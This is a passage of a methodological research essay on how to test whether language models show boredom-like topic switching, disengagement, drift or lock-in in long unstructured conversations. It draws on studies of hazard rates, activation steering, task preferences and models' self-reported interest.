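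With the made-up values |*m*|² = 0.8 and *r* = 0.7, the distance is 0.06 after one step and 0.166 after five, and it levels off at 0.2. This is similar to the plateau at 0.192 in the thousand-round conversations by Kong and colleagues, so a plateau can occur without narrowing or boredom. But a stationary process can't explain why the effective number of topics also fell in those runs, because its range doesn't change.

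Two other null models are useful. In a random walk, each turn is the previous one plus a random step, and nothing keeps the text near an average. If the average step has a cosine distance of *s*, the expected distance from the start is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. A shuffled transcript contains the real turns in random order. The table compares the three, using the same average step of 0.06 for the random walk and shuffling the turns of the stationary process:

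| Turns after the start | Stationary process | Random walk | Shuffled turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

A random walk is a rough model of drift. It ends up far from its starting point even though its steps don't depend on how stale the topic has become, and a boundary detector will probably find topic shifts along the way. Running the detector on simulated random walks would show how many shifts to expect from drift alone.

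Null models can also correct a common reading of plateaus. *Drift No More?* measures how far a model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of GPT-4.1, and fits the change at each turn to the current value:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ.

The paper takes a negative *b* as a sign of a force restoring the model to an equilibrium at −*a*/*b*. But for any stationary series whose neighbouring values have a correlation of *r*, the expected value of *b* is *r* − 1. Independent random numbers therefore give −1, and shuffling a series would make the apparent pull stronger. The paper's comparison with reminders is more convincing. Restating the goal lowered the estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, although those conversations had a task.

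Shuffling all the turns is too easy a test for most purposes, because any coherent text differs from its shuffled version. A more useful test leaves the turns in place and shifts all the topic boundaries by the same random number of turns, wrapping around at the end. If novelty is no lower before the real boundaries than before the shifted ones, the test gives no evidence that switches follow staleness.

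This works well against a model that switches at random, because every turn is then equally likely to be the last on its topic. But if topics become more likely to end the longer they last for some other reason, the real boundaries will follow turns late in a topic, which are usually staler too. Researchers therefore need to know how the switching hazard changes with dwell time.

### Do topics become more likely to end?

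A model that switches at random has a constant hazard. Suppose that every turn has a 0.2 probability of being the last on its topic. In a second invented model, the probability is 0.05 after the topic's first turn, 0.10 after the second, and so on. The average dwell times are almost the same, but the distributions differ:

| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Average dwell time | 5 turns | 5.3 turns |
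| Most common dwell time | 1 turn | 4 or 5 turns |
| Topics that last only one turn | 20% | 5% |
| Topics that last more than ten turns | 11% | 3% |

Researchers estimate the hazard at a given age by dividing the number of topics that ended at that age by the number that reached it. A topic still going when the transcript stops counts as having reached each age up to that point, but not as having ended.

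Pooling topics with different hazards can make topics seem to get more stable with age when none of them do, and it could hide a real rise in the hazard. Suppose that half of all topics have a constant hazard of 0.4 and the other half a constant hazard of 0.1. The combined hazard is 0.25 after the first turn, but only 0.13 after the sixth, because most of the short-lived topics have already ended. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between models, opening sentences and subjects.

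In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) put fifty agents with different personas into a simulated social world without a goal, and ran it ten times. They report that the longer two agents had been in contact, the more likely they were to continue, so the hazard of contact ending fell. After seven consecutive hours, the probability of continuing levelled off near 0.9 per hour.

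If agents got bored of each other, we might expect the opposite. But some pairs may have suited each other better from the start. Some pairs formed lasting ties in several of the ten runs, more often than chance would explain, which supports this. Two agents can also stay in contact while changing the subject, so the finding doesn't directly apply to topics.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses a simpler method, which treats a conversation as moving between two states and counts how often each state follows the other. If the states were "stale" and "fresh", the two probabilities of staying in the same state would add up to 1 if the current state had no effect on the next, and to more than 1 if states tended to persist. This sum could help detect lock-in, but the basic version of the method assumes that the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. It therefore can't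 represent a model that becomes more likely to switch the longer it stays in one state. The paper also tests versions that use more of the history.

### When do people change the subject?

Kérébel and Sackur (2026), in *Dynamics of the stream of thought*, measured how long 61 people's thoughts stayed on one topic. In runs of two to three minutes, people said whatever words came to mind, thought of words silently, or let their minds wander. They pressed a key whenever the topic changed. While their minds wandered, a topic lasted about 20 seconds on average.

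The researchers compared four explanations for the timing. A constant hazard fitted best for only 2 people, and an inner metronome with some noise for 10. For 46 people, the best fit was accumulation to a threshold, in which something builds up at a steady but noisy rate and the topic changes when it reaches a certain level. A version with an added delay fitted best for another 2. If *γ* is the rate and *α* the threshold, accumulation gives a Wald distribution of durations,

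*f*(*t*) = *α* / √(2π*t*³) × exp(−(*α* − *γt*)² / (2*t*)),

with an average of *α*/*γ*. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls slightly towards a constant level. A transcript could therefore fit this model even if its longest topics didn't keep becoming more likely to end.

Accumulation resembles growing boredom, but Kérébel and Sackur didn't measure boredom, and it's unclear what accumulates. People with more symptoms of inattention had lower thresholds (a correlation of −0.41), and Kérébel and Sackur suggest that a low threshold may reflect a low tolerance for boredom. When people said words aloud, two distances in meaning helped to predict a key press: the distance between the latest word and the one before it, and the distance between the latest word and the topic's first word. So did the time since the last key press, which was a better predictor than the total distance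 covered from word to word.

A bigger problem comes from a control task in which people saw a list of words someone else had produced and pressed a key to divide it into groups. The Wald distribution fitted best for 54 of them, even though the words were not their own. Kérébel and Sackur consider whether thoughts might drift without clear boundaries, with people pressing the key once enough small differences have added up. They think real transitions are more likely, partly because thresholds in the control task had no significant correlation with inattention.

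That argument is reasonable for people, but it doesn't solve the problem for transcripts. If an annotator reads a slowly drifting text and marks a new topic whenever the content has changed enough, the hazard will rise with dwell time. A minimum topic length would have a similar effect, because no topic could end before reaching it. A rising hazard is therefore evidence against purely random switching, but not against drift.

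### What runs low before a switch?

Mildner and Tamir (2024), in *Why do we think?*, propose that the timing of topic changes can show what purpose they serve. If people leave a topic because it no longer provides something, that thing should be scarce just before the change and plentiful just after it.

Researchers collected 3,359 responses from people who spoke or typed their thoughts for two minutes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and kept 2,901. Software divided each response into thoughts and grouped them into topics of about three thoughts each. The researchers then tested two possible functions of spontaneous thought. If it helps to organise memories, they reasoned, there should be little episodic detail (the specifics of particular events) just before a jump to a new topic. If it keeps people focused on their current concerns, there should be few words related to the pandemic at that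 point.

Episodic detail followed the predicted pattern. Pandemic words were most common right after a jump, as predicted, but they also became more common just before the next one. By the study's reasoning, running out of things to say about the pandemic wasn't why people changed topics.

The effects were very small. A change of one standard deviation in a thought's position before the jump was associated with a change of 0.022 standard deviations in episodic detail. The jumps were also hard to locate. Human coders agreed modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.41, and agreement between the coders and the software was 0.30.

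A quantity can also decline before a jump without causing it. The first thought about a memory may need to mention who was there and where it happened, while later ones can leave this out. If every topic lasted exactly three thoughts, episodic detail would then be lowest before each jump, whatever caused the jumps. Novelty in a transcript has the same problem, since the first turn on a new subject nearly always scores high.

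The better comparison is between topics of the same age. A logistic regression can make it, with one observation per turn:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a*(*d*) + *b*₁*N* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*C*.

Here *h* is the probability that the topic ends after this turn, and *a*(*d*) is a separate constant for each dwell time *d*. *N* is the average novelty of the last few turns, *D* is how far the text has moved since the topic began, and *C* is the number of tokens in the context.

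If staleness drives switching, *b*₁ should be negative. Suppose *b*₁ is −0.5 with *N* measured in standard deviations. If a topic of average novelty has a 5% chance of ending, an equally old topic one standard deviation less novel has an 8% chance. If the boundaries only reflect drift, *b*₂ should be positive and *b*₁ should be close to zero or positive.

Dwell time and context length increase together within a topic, but topics start at different points in a run. A topic that has lasted 20 turns might have started after 5 turns or after 300, which lets the regression separate their effects. Once the context window is full, context length stops changing, so researchers also need runs with different window sizes.

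People who haven't seen the novelty scores should mark the boundaries. If software finds the boundaries using the same embeddings used to compute the novelty scores, the two will be related by construction.

Lock-in could also hide an effect of staleness on switching. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, loops generally lasted until the final turn, so the stalest text would have had the lowest switching hazard. If a model sometimes leaves stale subjects and sometimes falls into loops, the two patterns could cancel out and bring *b*₁ to zero. Estimating separate effects for moderately stale turns and near-exact repetition would help tell them apart.

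Even a clearly negative *b*₁ could arise because the model has learned to sum up a subject before leaving it, as people often do. A sentence such as "So that is how a lighthouse lens works" adds nothing new, and a change of subject often follows. The low novelty would then be part of how the model ends a topic rather than the reason for ending it.

### Making a subject stale on purpose

An experiment can tell disengagement apart from drift. Researchers could stop a run in the middle of a topic, such as lighthouse lenses, and write two versions of the last ten turns. In one version, every turn adds a new fact about the topic. In the other, the turns only reword facts the model has already given, without summing up. Both versions have the same length and end with the same sentence. If the model changes the subject more often after the reworded version, over many continuations, the lack of new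 facts probably caused the extra switches.

The same experiment can test for disengagement. If the continuations after the stale version stay on lenses but become shorter and vaguer, the model has disengaged in response to staleness. Drift would produce no consistent difference between the versions, because both give the next turn the same sentence to build on.

A model might also imitate the stale turns, which would look like disengagement. Varying the style of those turns helps tell the two apart. For example, the stale turns could be long and detailed but still repeat old facts. If the model then writes short continuations, imitation is a less likely explanation.

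### Does new material bring the content back?

Research on habituation has a similar problem, because an animal can stop responding to a stimulus for several reasons. *Learning in Plants* defines habituation as a decrease in response to a repeated stimulus, and notes that researchers must rule out sensory adaptation and motor fatigue before they call it learning. Typical signs of habituation include spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns after a long break, and dishabituation, in which a strong new stimulus brings the response back.

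An experiment in *Temporally specific engagement of distinct neuronal circuits regulating olfactory habituation in Drosophila* shows how to test for dishabituation. After four minutes of exposure to an odour, fruit flies avoided it less. A single electric shock to the feet restored their avoidance to its original level, but didn't change avoidance in flies that hadn't been exposed to the odour before. Without that control, the recovery could have been explained by the shock making all flies more likely to avoid things.

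Researchers can test for disengagement by inserting an unrelated passage into a stale stretch of a transcript and then bringing back the old subject. If the model was disengaged, its next turns on that subject might contain more than they did before the interruption. Researchers should also insert the same passage into fresh stretches. If the content improves just as much there, the passage may be helping the model write regardless of whether it was disengaged. The test also requires that there be more to say about the old subject, which researchers can check by looking for unused facts in separate runs about it.

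Kong and colleagues came closest to this test. In three 200-round runs, they added unrelated passages to the models' prompts every 30 rounds, without saving the passages in memory. The text moved away briefly but didn't take a lasting new direction. Its distance from the opening was about 0.05 higher than in the standard runs, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence about boredom, because the passages came on a fixed schedule, whether or not the subject was stale. The study also didn't measure whether the models had more to say afterwards.

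In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) had GPT-4o mini repeatedly continue its own text for 30 steps, then clustered the endings by meaning. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If 50% of runs ended in a different cluster after an insertion, only 15 percentage points would be above the rate expected by chance.

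How long an insertion affects a run also depends on what stays in the context. When the model could read only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. With the full history in context, about half of runs did. A model that returns to its old subject may therefore no longer have the new material in its context, which could explain why the effect was so brief in Kong and colleagues' runs.

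### Clearing the context but keeping the subject

Spontaneous recovery has no direct equivalent in a language model, because the model doesn't change while idle. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, flies that had stopped jumping in response to an odour recovered fully after about 60 minutes, which helped to rule out damage. The closest equivalent to rest for a model is clearing its context.

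*A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* describes a theory in which part of the decline in responding fades with time, while another part depends on the animal being in the same surroundings. In a language model with fixed weights, any lasting decline has to come from the context or other stored text. Clearing all of that text and then naming the current subject in one neutral sentence should therefore restore the model's output.

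Clearing the context removes both the stale text and its length, so this result alone would prove little. To separate the two effects, a second version should fill the context with an equal amount of text about other subjects before naming the current subject.

Researchers would also have to measure novelty and effort separately. After a reset, a model may write a full, lively explanation with renewed effort, but only repeat one from the original transcript. Kong and colleagues' runs without long-term memory did not test such a reset, because the models could still read the recent dialogue.

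### Giving a model another run's history

Swapping histories shows how much of a behaviour comes from the earlier text. Alisch and colleagues exchanged the memories and conversation states of two agents and restarted their world. From the next turn on, each agent behaved like the one whose history it had received, even though it had kept its own persona. On personality tests, transplanted memories moved agents an average of about 60% of the way towards the donor across twenty pairs. All the pairs used the same authoritarian donor, so the size of the effect may not apply more widely.

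One test is to give a model's stale transcript to other models. If many models leave the subject or write less at the same point, the text alone is probably enough to cause the change. If only one does, the change depends on the model. Swapping complete transcripts between two runs of the same model with the same prompt would be pointless, because each copy would continue the other's transcript.

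*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares three ways to pass on a history: unchanged, without the earlier model's reasoning, or as a summary. Comparing the full text with the summary is useful here because a summary can keep the points already made while removing the repetitive wording. If the new model leaves the subject after both the full text and the summary, exhausted content is probably enough to cause the switch. If only the full text has an effect, the wording or the length may be responsible, so the summary needs unrelated text added to match the full text's length.

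### Offering a way out

A model in a closed conversation may stay on a subject because nothing prompts it to change. Researchers could therefore send a neutral message at set points saying that the model may continue, choose another subject or stop, varying the order of the three options. Because the message can itself suggest a change, they should compare how often the model switches or stops when the conversation has become repetitive with how often it does so when the conversation is still introducing new ideas.

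The offer should go to a copy of the run, so that it doesn't affect the original. For their personality tests, Alisch and colleagues similarly saved the agents' states at eleven points and tested copies outside the simulated world.

To check for something like fatigue, a copy can also answer a standard question about an unrelated subject. If the answer is as good at stale points as at fresh ones, any loss of effort is specific to the current subject. If the answer at stale points is also short and vague, the whole context is probably making the model write worse.

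### What each pattern predicts

The tests should give different results for the four patterns:

| Test | Boredom-like switching | Disengagement without switching | Drift | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stale and fresh topics of the same age | Stale topics end sooner | Effort is lower on stale topics, but they end no sooner | No difference once distance travelled is in the analysis | Stale topics almost never end |
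| Make the subject stale on purpose | More switches | Shorter or vaguer turns on the same subject | No consistent difference | The repetition continues |
| Insert unrelated text, then return to the subject | More new content than before, at least briefly | Effort recovers, at least briefly | The text builds on whatever came last | The old loop may return |
| Clear the context but keep the subject | The next switch comes later | Effort returns to its opening level | The text drifts again, perhaps by another route | Normal text, perhaps followed by a new loop |
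| Give a stale history to another model | An earlier switch, if that model responds similarly | Lower effort, if that model responds similarly | The text builds on the last few turns | The new model may continue the loop |
| Offer a new subject | The model accepts more often at stale points | Uncertain | The model accepts about equally often | The model may ignore the offer |

The last two rows are the least certain. A disengaged model might readily take up a new subject, or give the shortest possible answer and continue as before. Models may also differ so much that one model's stale history has no effect on another model that receives it.

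Some behaviour is hard to classify. Near the end of the conversations in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Nemotron repeated slogans and GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased with a fixed template, which both look like lock-in. Claude Haiku's comments on the conversation itself, however, could count as leaving the subject or as lock-in to a style. Researchers need a rule for such cases before they look at the results.

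Kong and colleagues, Szeider, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, and *Attractor States* didn't estimate how the switching hazard depends on novelty. They also didn't make subjects stale on purpose, clear the context while keeping the subject, or offer a way out at matched stale and fresh points. Other researchers may have run some of these tests. Kong and colleagues and Kaplanski used insertions, and Alisch and colleagues swapped histories, to answer different questions, but their work shows that parts of the method are practical.

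### A protocol to register in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. It is especially useful here because transcripts offer so many possible measures that one of them will probably show a dip before a switch. The study could go like this:

1. **Generate the runs.** For each model, produce 40 runs of 300 turns from ten neutral opening sentences, with two context window sizes. Use the same temperature and names throughout, and no invitation to explore. At one switch every 20 turns, this gives about 600 switches. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise in the hazard requires at least 190 or so switches if half the turns are stale, and at least 530 or so if only a tenth are.

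2. **Mark the topics.** Have at least two people mark boundaries using a written rule, without seeing any scores. Mix in some artificial transcripts, made by joining passages from long topics at points chosen by rolling a die. Staleness can't have caused the switches in these, so the analysis should find no effect.

3. **Define staleness.** Score each turn by its distance to the nearest of the previous 20 turns, and average over the last three turns before a possible switch. Set the cutoff for "stale" on separate transcripts, and repeat the analysis with a second embedding model.

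4. **Measure effort separately.** Record the length of each turn and the number of specific details in it, whether or not they are new. Use the standard question to test copies of the run for a general decline. Don't combine effort and novelty into one score, because a long, detailed turn can be completely stale.

5. **Run the regression.** The main result is *b*₁, with dwell time, distance travelled and context length in the model. Resample whole runs to calculate the uncertainty, since turns in the same run aren't independent.

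6. **Run the interventions.** Choose 50 stale and 50 fresh points with similar dwell times and context lengths. At each one, generate 20 continuations of ten turns under six conditions: no change, an unrelated passage, a cleared context, a context filled with other text, a different model, and an offer to change the subject. That makes 12,000 continuations. At the fresh points, also compare continuations after deliberately stale and deliberately fresh versions of the last ten turns. Score only the text that the model writes afterwards, and treat each point as one observation, however many continuations it has.

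7. **Fix the conclusions in advance.** For example:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Stale topics end sooner, and making a topic stale causes more switches | Boredom-like switching |
| Stale topics end sooner, but making a topic stale has no effect | Possibly a habit of summing up before moving on |
| Making a topic stale lowers effort but doesn't cause switches, and the standard answers stay good | Disengagement from the subject |
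| Effort falls and the standard answers get worse too | A general decline, perhaps from the long context |
| Only distance travelled predicts the boundaries | Drift |
| The stalest topics almost never end | Lock-in |

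## Do choices, self-reports and internal activity agree with the transcript?

All the measures so far come from the text a model writes. A fall in novelty would be a more convincing sign of boredom-like behaviour if something else changed at the same points, such as the model's internal activity, its choices, or its ratings of its own interest. Researchers have studied all three, though mostly in short tasks rather than unstructured transcripts.

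### Inside a model that is listing animals

*Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) examined five small open models as they listed animals, a task researchers also give to people. Each model produced 100 lists from a prompt that began "Name as many different animals as you can". An animal counted as a switch if it shared no category with the one before it, such as a hamster after a shark.

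A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a set of numbers. Leckie and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer's numbers which words the model is likely to produce. They took the 25 highest-ranked words and counted the animals that belonged to the current category and that the model hadn't yet named. For example, if the model has just named shark and the only new sea animals among the 25 words are dolphin, squid and seal, the count is three.

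The model was more likely to switch when this count was lower. A ready-made lens existed for four of the five models, and in three of those the count predicted switches better than the total number of unnamed animals in the category. Leckie and colleagues interpret this as the kind of foraging that one theory proposes people do when they list words.

However, the count can fall for two reasons. The model may have named the sea animals on its internal list, or pets may have pushed them out of the top 25. In the second case, the model has not run out of sea animals, and the lens is only showing early what it will write next. That would also explain why the count predicts switches better than the whole category does. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording whether each animal left the top 25 because the model had named it or because something else replaced it.

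Leckie and colleagues also looked for a general signal of switching. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity just before a model named each animal, and tested it on categories it hadn't seen in training. In the largest model, Gemma-2-9B, the classifier at the best layer scored a switch above a non-switch 72% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The score also rose gradually as a model named more animals from one category, much like the build-up that Kérébel and Sackur inferred from the timing of people's key presses.

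The classifier gives a direction *d* in the model's internal activity, and the researchers used it to change the model's behaviour, a technique called steering. While the model wrote, they replaced the activity *h* of one layer with

*h* + *s* × *r* × *d*,

where *d* has length 1, *r* is the typical length of *h*, and *s* sets the strength. With *s* = 0.5, Gemma-2-9B's switch rate rose from 0.29 to 0.70 per animal, and with *s* = −0.5 it fell to 0.07. At those rates, the model would stay in a category for about 3.4 animals without steering, 1.4 with positive steering and 14 with negative steering. At the most effective layers, these effects clearly exceeded those of random changes of the same size, although negative steering worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B.

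One published list with negative steering begins "Horse, Dog, Cat, Cow, Pig, Goat, Chicken, Cow, Rabbit, Pig, Goat, Cow". The prompt asked for different animals, but the first 21 names include only ten. The example with a random change of the same size has no repeats. This is only one list, but it suggests that a model may repeat itself when something suppresses its tendency to switch. Some cases of lock-in could have a similar cause.

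Steering shows that this direction influences how often the model switches topics. It doesn't show that a shortage of material causes the switches, because a program that switched topics at random could also have a setting for how often it switched.

### From word lists to conversation

As in the study by Paris-Colombo and colleagues, the instructions themselves encourage switching. A category of animals also contains a limited number of items that researchers can count, unlike a conversation about lighthouse lenses. In addition, the interpretability lens detects single words, not whether the model has more to say about them. "Glass" could stay among the 25 strongest words long after the model had made its last point about glass.

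Leckie and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to natural speech or larger models. The general switching direction is probably the best part to reuse, because it doesn't depend on a list of category members. Researchers could take the direction from the animal lists and, without changing it, measure activity along it in unstructured transcripts. If activity rises before the topic shifts marked by human annotators, the direction isn't specific to lists. The measurement should come before any phrase such as "Leaving lenses aside", because after that the switch is already visible in the text. Steering along the same direction would show whether it also changes how long topics last.

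### Choosing less of a tedious task

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Each model had to name its choice and then do the work. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Most pairs ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160, and each model made 900 choices.

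Longer tasks might put a model off whatever they involve, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks at similar output lengths. For each task they fitted

*P*(shorter) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* log₂ *T*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens that the shorter version takes. They averaged this probability over a range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that chose the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones would have a gap of 0.3.

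Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The difference had a correlation of 0.83 with a general capability index among the nine models that always reason before answering, and a correlation of 0.58 among the nine that don't, which was not statistically significant.

Some of that trend could come from models that choose by position. In the study's other experiments, several models strongly favoured either the first option or the second, and this was more common among models that didn't reason first. A model that always took the first option would choose the shorter version half the time in every task, so its gap would be 0 even if it would otherwise avoid tedium.

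The tedious tasks also have correct answers, unlike the creative ones. A model sorting 160 words has more chances to make a mistake than one sorting 80, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. The models may therefore have been avoiding errors. A tedious task with almost no risk of error, such as copying out a word many times, would help test this.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time, which is closer to an unstructured transcript. In each session, a model had up to ten turns with a terminal, web access and a tool for ending the session. More capable models covered more topics per session (correlation of 0.56), but they also used more turns (0.66), so they may not have switched topics more often per turn. It would be useful to know whether models with a larger tedium gap switch more often than others of similar capability.

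### A dislike of tedium is not yet boredom

In the tedium experiment, the model chooses before doing any of the work. A person who dislikes filing may avoid it even if they haven't filed anything that day. Boredom builds up during an activity, so a test for it has to vary how much of the activity the model has already done.

One way to tell boredom from dislike would be to have a model sort word lists for a while and then choose between sorting another list and writing Roman numerals, with the two options matched for length. Other runs would start with Roman numerals and end with the same choice. A model that just dislikes sorting should avoid it whichever task came first, while a model that has become bored should avoid whichever task it has been doing. The experiments with pleasant and unpleasant pictures that Bieleke and colleagues cite follow the same logic.

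A model that kept choosing the familiar task would be harder to interpret. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, which could hide a weak tendency to leave. Varying the amount of earlier work would help, because boredom should make the model more likely to leave as the work goes on.

### Asking a model how interested it is

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own interest with an internal measure. Its first version, from March 2026, mainly used Llama-3.2-3B in 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday subjects such as meal planning, with another model playing the user.

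For the internal measure, the model answered neutral questions twice, once when told to act bored and once when told to act interested. The average difference in its internal activity between the two conditions gave a direction from bored to interested. A later response's interest score is its position along that direction.

After every turn, Martorell made a copy of the conversation and added a request for a rating from 0 to 9. The model kept giving the same few digits, so Martorell calculated an expected rating from the probability *P*(*i*) of each digit:

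expected rating = Σ *i* × *P*(*i*).

If a model gives the rating 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, it will answer 7 every time the program picks the most likely token, but its expected rating is 7.4. Expected ratings calculated this way had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the internal interest score, and 0.96 in the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

A later version of the study, with eight models and 100 conversations per model, reversed that conclusion. From the first turn to the tenth, the average interest rating rose by 0.86 points, while the internal score moved 0.51 standard deviations towards bored. After Martorell adjusted for the general trend over turns, the score before the question was almost unrelated to the rating, which was only 0.02 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in the score. For the score just after the question, the rating was 0.27 standard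 deviations higher.

Asking the question had changed the score. Asking about interest moved it by about 5.3 standard deviations towards bored, and asking for a rating of length, which is unrelated to emotion, moved it by 5.2. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering before the question changed the interest rating by only 0.02 points, while steering from the question onwards changed it by 0.64. Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response, instead of how it felt now, barely helped.

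The instructions behind the internal measure probably explain the large shift. The bored version included the instruction "Keep responses minimal", and a rating question calls for a single digit. A model about to write one digit may therefore score as bored whatever the question is about. Shorter replies could also lower the score during a conversation, so comparisons within a transcript should use turns of equal length. Otherwise, the score might only reflect how much the model writes and not provide independent evidence of boredom.

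The ratings weren't very specific either. Martorell also tested wellbeing, focus and impulsivity. In nine of the 32 combinations of model and concept, the rating was most closely associated with the internal score for the same concept, compared with the eight expected by chance.

### Does reported motivation predict effort?

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to rate, on a scale up to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The ratings were repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two sessions. Repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, tended to get low ratings, and programming tasks got high ones.

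The motivation ratings that models gave before a task had a correlation of 0.31 with the effort a judge model saw in the answer, and 0.18 with the answer's length. Ratings therefore account for about 3% of the variation in length, so a low rating is little help in predicting whether a particular answer will be short. The ratings also agreed with the models' choices. When a model chose the same task twice from a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. Nahum and colleagues told the models to carry out the chosen task, but stopped the text before the models started it.

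These correlations are across different tasks, so a model could produce them by recognising that counting to a billion is the kind of task people find tedious, without any change in the model itself. The type of task alone explained 68% of the variation in ratings, and the ratings correlated at 0.47 with what human participants thought a typical person would feel. For boredom, the relevant comparison is between ratings of the same subject at different points in a transcript.

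The researchers also added short messages meant to raise or lower motivation. In one, they told the model that its effort would make no difference, "so there is no point in trying hard". This message and a similar one about the task being meaningless lowered the ratings and made the answers shorter and worse. But a model may treat such a message as an instruction to do less, and its reported motivation and effort would then both fall because of the message.

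### A tool described as giving relief

Wording can also change a rating when the situation stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task. The models had to submit data for approval to a program that rejected every submission, for a new reason each time. With each action, the model had to describe its current state in words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7.

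The models also had a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and resetting the system to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a message that the reset was complete. After the models used it, their unpleasantness ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3. None of the 200 runs completed the task.

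A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect. When Szeider kept the relief description but replaced the tool's message with a neutral one, the ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to lower them. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task did not remove the effect in two of the four models.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the models decided when to use the tool. The relief tool's description told them to use it when they noticed strain, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool's description didn't mention strain. Triggering both tools at random points would remove this difference. Still, ratings were lower across whole sessions when the relief tool was available, which a temporary peak wouldn't explain.

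A change of subject in an unstructured transcript could work like the relief tool. If a model writes "It's refreshing to turn to something new" and then gives a higher interest rating, the rating may reflect the word "refreshing". To check, researchers could remove the emotional language from the switch, keep the new subject, and ask for the rating again.

### Recording all three without changing the subject

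Szeider's method of asking for a rating with every action wouldn't suit an unstructured transcript. The questions would keep bringing up the model's own state, which could easily become the new subject. Asking on a copy, as Martorell did, avoids this, and the same approach works for choices:

| Measure | How to record it | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | Feed the saved transcript back through the model and read each turn, adding no text | Random directions, and turns of equal length |
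| Choice | On one copy, offer one or two more paragraphs on the current subject, and have the model write what it chooses | Both orders of the options, and the same offer at fresh points |
| Self-report | On another copy, ask for one rating of interest from 0 to 9 | A rating of something neutral, such as formality, and an outside model's rating of the same text |

The choice between one paragraph and two adapts the tedium experiment to the current subject. If staleness matters, the model should choose one paragraph more often on a stale subject than on a fresh one. The offer should be made only once per copy, because repeating the question could itself become tedious.

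Internal readings require a record of what was in the context at every turn. Without it, the replay could include text that the model no longer had when it wrote the original. The readings also require access to the model's internal activity, which outside researchers normally have only for open models. Choices and sampled ratings work with closed models too.

Researchers should fix the recording points in advance, such as every tenth turn. If they choose points where the text already looks dull, ordinary variation will make the next reading look like a recovery. A run of 300 turns would have 30 recording points. Each point would need four short copies, one for each of the two choice orders, one for the interest rating and one for the neutral rating, for a total of 120 per run.

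Comparing the self-report with an outside model's rating shows whether the self-report adds anything to the transcript. If the outside model can predict the interest ratings just as well from the transcript, the ratings may only describe the text. Martorell cites work in which classifiers that saw only the input matched models in several cases where the models appeared to report on their own states.

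All three measures still depend on the same text. Repeated wording could lower the interest rating, shift the internal activity and make a short continuation more likely, even if the model had no general tendency to leave stale subjects. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a person's questionnaire answers and heart rate. A stricter test would add each measure to the hazard analysis alongside novelty and topic age. If the switching direction found in animal lists still helps predict when a conversation will change topic, it contains information that is not in the novelty score.
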